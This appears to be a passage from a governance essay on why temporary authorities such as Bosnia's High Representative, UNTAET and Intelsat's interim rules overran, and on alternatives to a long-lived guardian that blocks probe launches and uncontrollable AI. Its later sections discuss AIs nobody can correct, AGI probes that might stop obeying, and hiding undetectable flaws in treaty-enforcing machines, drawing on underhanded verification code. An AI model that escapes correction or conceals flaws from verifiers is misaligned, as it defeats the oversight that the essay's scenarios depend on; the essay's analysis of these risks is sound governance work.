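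In February 2008, before that date arrived, the Steering Board replaced it with conditions that the High Representative had recommended. The PIC Steering Board's *Declaration by the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2008) lists five objectives for Bosnia's politicians:

- divide public property between the state and lower levels of government
- settle who owns military property
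- complete the arrangements for Brčko, a disputed district
- put public finances on a sustainable basis
- entrench the rule of law

The list, known as "5+2", also sets two conditions. Bosnia had to sign an association agreement with the European Union, which it did in June 2008, and the Steering Board had to judge the situation positively. Because of the last condition, Bosnia's politicians could complete everything else and still not be entitled to closure.

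OHR blames chronic disagreement among the main parties for the gridlock that followed. That is a fair description, but the conditions for closing the office made it easy for such disagreement to keep it open. A party that wanted the office to stay could block one objective, and a party that wanted it gone might have to concede something valuable, such as control of public land. The office's power to impose laws may also have made it easier for politicians to leave unpopular laws to a foreigner.

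The office stayed open in 2026 after the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, resigned. Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026) reports that he resigned under pressure from the Trump administration. As he left, he argued that his successor should keep the same powers until local politicians showed they were ready to pass state laws, according to Dnevni avaz's *Šmit otkrio zašto je stvarno napustio BiH* (2026). The Steering Board failed to agree on a successor by its target date of 14 July. Louis Crishock, an American diplomat, has run the office as acting High Representative since 1 July, and the office's closure still depends on the 5+2 agenda, as Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026) reported on 1 December.

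Hardly any major power defends the office as a permanent institution, but the powers disagree on when and how it should close. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, confirmed that the EU, like the United States, wants to close it eventually, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026). Federalna's *Ambasada Rusije u BiH* (2026) reported on 4 December, during talks on a new High Representative, that Russia considers the post vacant and wants the office closed as soon as possible. The EU still backed the office in carrying out the 5+2 agenda when it addressed the Security Council in October, and hoped an EU citizen would quickly be appointed to lead it, according to EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026).

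In October Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, proposed appointing a last High Representative with one task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). This would restore a deadline 18 years after the Steering Board dropped one. The Board could still extend the new deadline, as it extended an earlier one in 2007.

By contrast, the authorisation of the peacekeeping force in the same country expires every year unless the Security Council renews it. Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force* (2026) reports that all 15 members voted on 30 October 2026 to renew it for another 12 months. So expiry by default has not ended the force either. But any one of the five permanent members could end its authorisation by vetoing a renewal, whereas Russia has pressed for years to close the OHR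 and cannot do so alone.

### The United Nations in East Timor

In August 1999, 78.5% of voters in East Timor rejected autonomy within Indonesia, which had occupied the territory since 1975. Militias supported by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and destroyed much of East Timor's infrastructure. An Australian-led force restored order. On 25 October the UN Security Council created a transitional administration, UNTAET, and gave it all legislative and executive power, including control of the courts. Its head, the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Vieira de Mello, could make law by signing a regulation.

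The UN's administration of East Timor was probably the closest it has come to governing a country outright. The Security Council authorised it only until 31 January 2001, when the mandate would lapse unless members voted to continue it. They extended it by a year and then by a few more months.

Meanwhile, the UN prepared a replacement. In 2000 Vieira de Mello divided a cabinet between Timorese and international members. Voters elected a constituent assembly in August 2001, and an all-Timorese cabinet took office the next month. The assembly asked for independence to take effect on 20 May 2002, and the Security Council endorsed that date almost seven months ahead. By independence day, the country had a constitution and an elected president, the former resistance leader Xanana Gusmão. The UN administration handed over power that day and ceased to exist.

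East Timor's institutions were still weak. A smaller UN mission with up to 5,000 troops stayed to support the new government, and the missions that followed were smaller still. In 2006 the government dismissed about 600 soldiers. Fighting broke out between parts of the army and the police, and around 150,000 people fled their homes. Foreign troops returned at the government's request, and the UN sent a new mission that stayed until the end of 2012.

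People could reasonably disagree about whether the UN left too early in 2002. An extra year or two of foreign rule might have produced a better police force, or only more resentment. But if leaving then was a mistake, others could partly correct it by coming back.

### Intelsat's interim arrangements

In 1964 a group of mostly Western countries formed a consortium, which became known as Intelsat, to build a single global system of communications satellites. The United States had by far the most advanced technology, so Comsat, a company that the US Congress had created two years earlier, managed the system. Comsat also held 61% of the votes at first. New members could dilute its share, but the agreement kept it above 50%.

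The other members accepted this partly because it was temporary. European governments expected to have stronger space industries by the time they renegotiated. A committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the members aimed to bring these into force a year later. If they missed that date, the interim rules would continue.

Intelsat's members missed their deadline for replacing the interim agreement by three years. The conference opened in Washington in February 1969 and did not agree on a text until May 1971. The new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973. It needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, who together had to hold at least two-thirds of the investment. With more than a third of the investment, the United States could have blocked the agreement and kept Comsat in charge.

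The United States gave way on several points instead. No member could now cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and Intelsat would eventually take over management from Comsat. In return, Comsat remained the largest investor and received a contract to keep running the satellites for another six years. The United States also had good reasons to keep the others satisfied, since a global telephone network is of little use to one country alone, and unhappy members could have put more money into their own regional satellites.

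This history partly supports MacAskill and Hadshar's use of Intelsat as a model, because the strongest member did give up its majority. But it probably did so because the other members still had something it wanted.

### Comparing the five

For each case, the table shows the time from the founding to the first date set for the end, and then to the actual end.

| Case | Planned and actual length | Could an outside power enforce the end? | Was a successor ready? | Who judged that it was time? | What did the holders lose by leaving? |
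|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome's second board | 1 year; some months longer | No, but its own army could | Yes, the old offices | The board | Protection from trial |
| Tutelage in China | 6 years; 19 on paper | No | No | The KMT | Control of the state, perhaps their lives |
| High Representative | 11½ years; almost 31 so far | Yes, if the main powers agreed | Partly | The Steering Board, advised by the office | Influence and jobs |
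| UN in East Timor | 15 months; 31 months | Yes, the Security Council | Mostly | The Security Council and an elected assembly | Very little |
| Intelsat's interim rules | 5 years; 8½ years | Only by bargaining | Yes, the same body with new rules | The member states together | A majority of votes, with compensation |

Outside enforcement seems to matter less than agreement among those who could enforce a deadline. The governments on the Steering Board could close the Bosnian office at their next meeting, and the office has no army to stop them. They have kept it open for 19 years past its first closing date because they disagree about what should follow. The Roman board faced no outside power but still fell quickly because it depended on soldiers who could abandon it.

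Who judges the conditions may matter more. The two longest delays were in China, where the ruling party decided whether the country was ready to do without it, and in Bosnia, where the supervisors decided but relied on advice from the office they were considering closing. That advice may have been honest. An official who deals with a country's problems every day will probably see more reasons to stay than a distant government would, and will get more of the blame if things go wrong after the office closes.

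A ready successor helped in East Timor and for Intelsat, where people knew months or years ahead who would take over. But whether a successor is ready depends partly on the outgoing authority. The UN spent two years putting Timorese politicians into office, while the KMT did little to prepare institutions that could replace it. Founders of a guardian could therefore make someone other than the guardian responsible for training its successor.

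What the holders stood to lose by leaving also fits the pattern. UN officials who left East Timor went on to other posts, and Vieira de Mello became the UN's human rights chief later that year, whereas Appius Claudius went to prison. The Council's founders could promise its officers pensions and immunity if they left on time, but immunity would also protect officers who had abused their power. A narrower promise that covered honest mistakes but not an attempt to stay would be better if the officers trusted later governments to keep it.

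Whether a mission continued or lapsed by default also made a difference, although all four triggers for dissolution can be delayed. The UN took over Kosovo in June 1999, four months before East Timor. The Security Council set up the Kosovo mission for an initial 12 months, after which it would continue unless the Council decided otherwise, and it was still there 25 years later. The East Timor mission would lapse unless the Council renewed it, and it ended in under three years. Other differences probably mattered more, since Indonesia had accepted that East Timor would leave, whereas Serbia and Russia rejected Kosovo's independence. But that dispute could keep the Kosovo mission going only because ending it required a decision.

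### How far the evidence reaches

We cannot tell from five cases which of these factors determined the outcomes. Four factors, each either favourable or unfavourable, can combine in 16 ways. Favourable factors also tend to occur together, as do unfavourable ones. Nearly all were favourable in East Timor and nearly all were unfavourable in China, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of a ready successor from the effect of an outside judge.

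All five cases here overran, but they don't show how often temporary authorities overrun in general, because people write more about authorities that stayed too long than about those that left quietly. Someone looking for reassuring examples could find many, most obviously the Roman dictators, who held emergency power for at most six months. In the traditional accounts, nearly all of them resigned in time, often within weeks, until Sulla and Caesar took the office on very different terms centuries later.

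These delays are a poor basis for forecasting how late a 200-year guardian would end, because nothing suggests that delays grow in proportion to the planned term. An office might end 20 years late whether its founders had planned for 10 years or 200. If delays did grow in proportion, the guardian would last about 320 years going by Intelsat's interim rules, and about 640 going by tutelage in China.

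The Council would also differ from all five bodies in several ways that suggest it would be harder to end. None of the five held a worldwide monopoly on force. The KMT faced Japan and then the Communists, and the UN administration relied on troops from governments that could recall them. A guardian that had disarmed its members would face far less pressure from rival armies or from governments able to withdraw troops.

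A guardian's longer term would probably also make it harder to end. The people who set the end date for the administration of East Timor were still in office when it came, and in most of the other cases many of the founders were still alive. After 200 years nobody would remember the world before the guardian, or feel personally bound by the promise to end it. A longer term gives people more time to prepare a successor, but the Bosnian case suggests that they may not use it.

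Governments would also be much more afraid of dismissing the Council too soon than the Steering Board was of closing the Bosnian office. The Board was worried about one country and could have sent people back if closure had gone badly, whereas the governments would be worried about launches that nobody could reverse. Even honest judges would therefore tend to extend the Council's term.

The Council's narrow mandate, however, should make it easier to replace. The UN had to leave behind courts, a police force and a tax system in East Timor. States would have governed themselves throughout the Council's term, so they would need to take over only its inspections and its power to block launches. The Council's founders would also know this history. Before it had any staff to object, they could make it expire by default and have people who do not work for it judge whether its time is up.

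Enforcement by AI could make a guardian either harder or easier to end. The Roman board fell because its soldiers left, and machines built to obey a guardian would not leave. But if the guardian's makers had reliably built the machines to stop on a fixed day, the machines would stop even if officials found a reason for a little more time, as officials in Bosnia and China always did.

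## Could irreversible acts be prevented without a central guardian?

If the 190 states never created a Council, nobody would have to persuade it to leave. But the states would still need some way to stop probe launches and uncorrectable AIs, and whatever method they chose could be just as permanent.

### The bare minimum

Ord accepts that centralising some of the work of safeguarding humanity would help, and he considers options from small improvements in existing agencies to new world institutions. But he guesses that the "bare minimum" of binding constraints, just enough to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future, would work better.

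States could use a short treaty to prevent the acts that the Council would block. Each state would ban unauthorised probe launches and uncorrectable AIs on its own territory, let the others inspect that territory, and join them in sanctions or even war against a state that broke the ban. The states could end the arrangement just by no longer enforcing it, because no separate body would have its own forces.

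A treaty with few rules might still have to last a very long time. In a passage reprinted in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, Ord writes that nations will not lightly give up the necessary sovereignty, and that their resolve would have to last. He takes national constitutions as proof that people can build constraints that last for hundreds of years. But a rule that lasts that long has to be hard for any one government to abandon, so the founders would still be binding people who had no say.

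The rules will stay minimal only if they need little enforcement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty against building superintelligence might need hardly any. An arms race would be so dangerous for everyone that no state would want to build superintelligence if it had even limited trust that the others were not doing so. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also favours cooperation, but expects that enforcement would have to be very strong, and perhaps sensitive to rather small violations, because AGI might give one state a decisive advantage.

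Both could be right about different acts. The table gives invented payoffs to one of two rival states.

| What the two states do | Payoff if the act is building an AI nobody can control | Payoff if the act is launching probes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Only this state goes ahead | 4 | 20 |
| Both go ahead | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival goes ahead | 0 | 0 |

With the AI, the state does best by holding back as long as it sees at least a 25% chance that its rival will do the same. Inspections could provide that much trust. With probes, the state does better by launching whatever its rival does, so trust alone cannot stop it. To deter a launch, the threat of punishment would have to make a successful launch less attractive than waiting, and the other states could punish it only after the probes had left.

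Leaders may also disagree about whether a superintelligence can be controlled. A president who believes the country's own engineers can control it will expect to gain from building it first, and will be much harder to deter than a president who expects to lose control.

### Coordination without a ruler

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of his three checks on competition: a world government, coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that no world government arises, a 60% chance that coordination then fails, and a 50% chance that defenders then lack a strong advantage. The chance that competition decides the future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. Someone could dismiss the danger only if they were very confident that at least one of the three checks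 will exist.

A world government would have even more power than the Council, so founding one would be harder to justify. Assadi suggests that encouraging states to coordinate may be more promising.

He takes an example of such coordination from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered fishing spots, far enough apart not to interfere with one another. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved one spot along every day. The fishers did all the monitoring and enforcement themselves. They could also have dropped the system after one bad season, so their decision to adopt it was easy to undo.

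Coordination of this kind suits slower dangers better. A fisher who cheated in Alanya could gain little more than a good day's catch, and the others could respond the next morning, whereas a state that launches probes may gain a galaxy, and its neighbours would have no later chance to stop it. Assadi's other example, the worldwide campaign to limit ozone-damaging CFCs, concerned harm that built up over years. If millions of parents began to choose their children's genes, governments would have decades to notice and negotiate.

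States could also put large sums in escrow when they join a treaty and forfeit the money if they break it. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues to do this for environmental treaties, and thinks it could work for peace treaties too. However, if a state values the stars at 100 years of its national income and thinks a launch has an even chance of success, only a deposit of more than 50 years' income would deter it, and no state could pay that much.

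A confederation strong enough to stop launches might also grow into a government. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. Americans then replaced the Articles with a much stronger constitution. A worldwide confederation could develop the same way, and people might never agree on when the founding act took place.

### Rivals who watch and limit one another

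Great powers might restrain each other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which countries hold back from dangerous AI projects because their rivals would sabotage them. This regime could arise without any explicit coordination, though early agreements against secret projects and tracking the location of all AI chips would help.

This regime of mutual threats doesn't require an irreversible act to set up, and any country can stop making threats whenever it likes. But it protects the world only while rivals can find and damage each other's projects. A country that hid a data centre, or buried it deeply enough, could go ahead with its project. An attack on the wrong building could also start a war.

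AI chips could make restraint more reliable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers an international agreement based on chips that can verify how their owners use them or enforce rules on that use. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), distinguishes agreements that only verify from those that enforce. If the chips only verify, each state proves that it is following the agreed norms, and the others retaliate if it does not, probably by also abandoning the norms. States can leave such an agreement fairly easily, and it gives them no new power to coerce.

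Chips that enforce the rules would be much harder to escape. Changing the rules would take an update signed by certain key states or by a large majority of members, and even the most powerful states could not easily leave on their own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that such a worldwide regime could be badly abused, and suggests requiring several major states to approve every rule. That would prevent one state from imposing a bad rule, but it would also make a bad rule already in force harder to repeal. If five states had to sign a repeal, and each had an independent 80% chance of signing, it would succeed only about a third of the time.

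The states could at least let the agreement lapse. If they stopped fitting the devices to new chips, most of the controlled chips would be obsolete within a decade or so, and the agreement would gradually lose its effect. The founders could preserve this option by never letting the rules cover what chip factories may produce.

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a looser scheme in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Rival AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and relax them as safeguards improved. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company could therefore probably leave just when the limit began to constrain it. In December,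 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned that the suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, misses what models learn later through reinforcement learning.

### Treaties enforced by AGI

Two rivals might both prefer to wait but be unable to trust each other's promises. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving that country 60% of what they are disputing. But once it had grown stronger on its new share, it could demand more, so its neighbour might prefer to fight now.

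In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that two countries could enforce a treaty indefinitely with the same methods that could keep a single world power's constitution in force. Each would also have to verify that the other had aligned all its military and police machines with the treaty. He thinks this will be possible, at least in principle, if researchers learn to understand an AGI's neural weights well enough. Both sides might well want such a treaty, since it would let them avoid wars and economic conflict.

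If the treaty banned probe launches, it would achieve much of what the Council is meant to do. There would be no Council officials with an interest in extending their own terms, and a faction that seized one of the two governments would still face the other country's machines.

Verification would be very difficult, however. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements, and shows how easily one side might cheat. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write code that looks innocent to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. In 2015, the task was to write a program for checking nuclear warheads before a country dismantled them. The winner's program changed the number of bytes it analysed, so an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then take credit for destroying weapons it still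 had.

That was ordinary code, which experts could read line by line, but nobody can read an AGI's weights that way. The risk also grows with the number of members. If 20 countries had military machines, and each had an independent 2% chance of hiding an undetected flaw in them, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one could break the treaty at will.

A treaty between two countries also leaves everyone else free to launch. The two countries could invite all the others to join, or use their machines to stop them from launching. Stopping them would make the two countries a guardian over people who never agreed to one.

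The treaty may be even harder to end than the Council. The states might keep enough forces of their own to remove a Council, but the machines that enforce the treaty are the two countries' armies. If both governments came to regret the treaty, they would have no other forces to use against it. Signing it could therefore be as irreversible as founding an AGI-run guardian, even though it would not create a world ruler.

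MacAskill notes that such treaties need not last indefinitely, so the countries could make theirs expire every 25 years unless both renewed it. If each had an independent 95% chance of renewing every time, the treaty would have about a 49% chance of lasting 200 years. With 20 members who all had to agree, the chance would be less than 0.1%. If a majority could renew the treaty for everyone, it would last much longer, but the outvoted countries would be bound by machines they could not switch off.

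### When defenders have the advantage

If defence were much easier than attack, people could reflect in peace without having to agree on anything. Assadi's example is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Farming peoples took over most of the good land on the continents, but for a long time their ships could not reach the most remote islands, so the islanders could keep their way of life. A country with equally good protection could spend 500 years on philosophy without worrying that its neighbours were building more tanks.

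Such a world could arise without anyone founding it, but it might be permanent. MacAskill points out that earlier periods of strong defence were temporary, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. If inventors one day discover nearly everything they can, no new weapon will upset the balance, and each group could keep whatever it held. A country's people would be safe from foreign conquest, but outsiders couldn't rescue them from a tyrant.

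The years before defence became strong could be especially dangerous. Assadi notes that groups might compete hard at first and live by their own values only once they were secure. Any group that expected this would have a reason to take as much as it could before then.

Strong defence also protects only what people already hold, and nobody holds the stars yet. Suppose the 190 states agree to divide the Milky Way into equal shares, but one launches probes early and they reach another state's share first. Strong defence would then help the state that broke the agreement keep what it took. To prevent this, the other state would have had to stop the probes before they left Earth, but if defence were strong there too, the launch site would be very hard to attack.

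Even if every state kept its word, the division would be an irreversible decision made before the reflection. If each state got an equal share, a citizen of Tuvalu would receive more than 100,000 times as much as a citizen of India. Equal shares for everyone now alive would be fairer to Indians, but would leave out people born later and any artificial minds that deserved a share. MacAskill warns that even a principled procedure might be misguided, and the owners could keep the results indefinitely.

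States could make the decision less drastic by deciding only who owns the stars and leaving for later what to do with them. The probes that MacAskill describes could carry an AGI and build radio telescopes to receive instructions from home. Each state could send probes to hold its share and wait while people on Earth continued to reflect. This would remove much of the reason to race. But the probes would have to keep following instructions for tens of thousands of years, because signals take that long to cross the galaxy. Nobody could recall a probe that stopped following instructions, and anyone who seized a state's transmitters could control all of its probes.

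### Reflection alongside growth

All these arrangements try to prevent certain acts while people think. Larks, the forum writer who feared that MacAskill's population rules might stop immigration, doubts that people would think well under such conditions. Hunters who misunderstand their prey go hungry, armies that misjudge the enemy lose, and firms that misread their customers go bankrupt. Larks argues that without these pressures, people can believe whatever is pleasant or fashionable. Japan shut out most of the world for more than two centuries, and Larks knows of no great advance that resulted.

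A lack of economic growth could make this worse. Without growth, one group can become richer only if another becomes poorer, so people put their effort into politics instead of production. Moral arguments are useful in such contests, and people will favour arguments that they deserve more. Larks would therefore let reflection happen alongside economic growth and the settlement of other galaxies.

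One objection is that competition tests beliefs about the world but not moral beliefs, since societies that kept slaves won many wars and grew rich. Larks answers that some moral questions depend partly on facts, such as what happens when people can choose freely, and that solving practical problems builds habits of careful thought that also help in ethics. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, consisting mainly of the example of Japan's isolation and an impression that universities are more vulnerable to bad ideas than businesses are.

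If settlement went ahead at once, the world would have no protection against the acts a guardian is meant to stop. Settlers could keep debating, and competition might correct their practical mistakes, but whoever arrived first could keep the stars. An AI that no one could correct would be worse, because people could not act on anything they learned from it. Larks's argument depends on people being able to survive their mistakes and change course.

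It is a much better argument for letting growth continue within the solar system. The states could leave trade, science and migration free and restrict only a few acts, as Ord's bare minimum would. The solar system has a billion times as much energy available as the sunlight reaching Earth, so even an economy that already used all that sunlight could grow by 2% a year for over 1,000 years before reaching the limit. At 30% a year, which AI might make possible, it would reach the limit in about 80 years. The states would still have to agree on how to share those resources.

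Growth would also make the remaining restrictions harder to enforce. Suppose a fleet of probes would cost the entire annual output of a superpower today. If everyone's income grew by 2% a year and the cost stayed the same, a company with a thousandth of the superpower's income could afford the fleet in about 350 years. A treaty that began by restraining a few great powers would then have to restrain thousands of companies and place inspectors in all of them.
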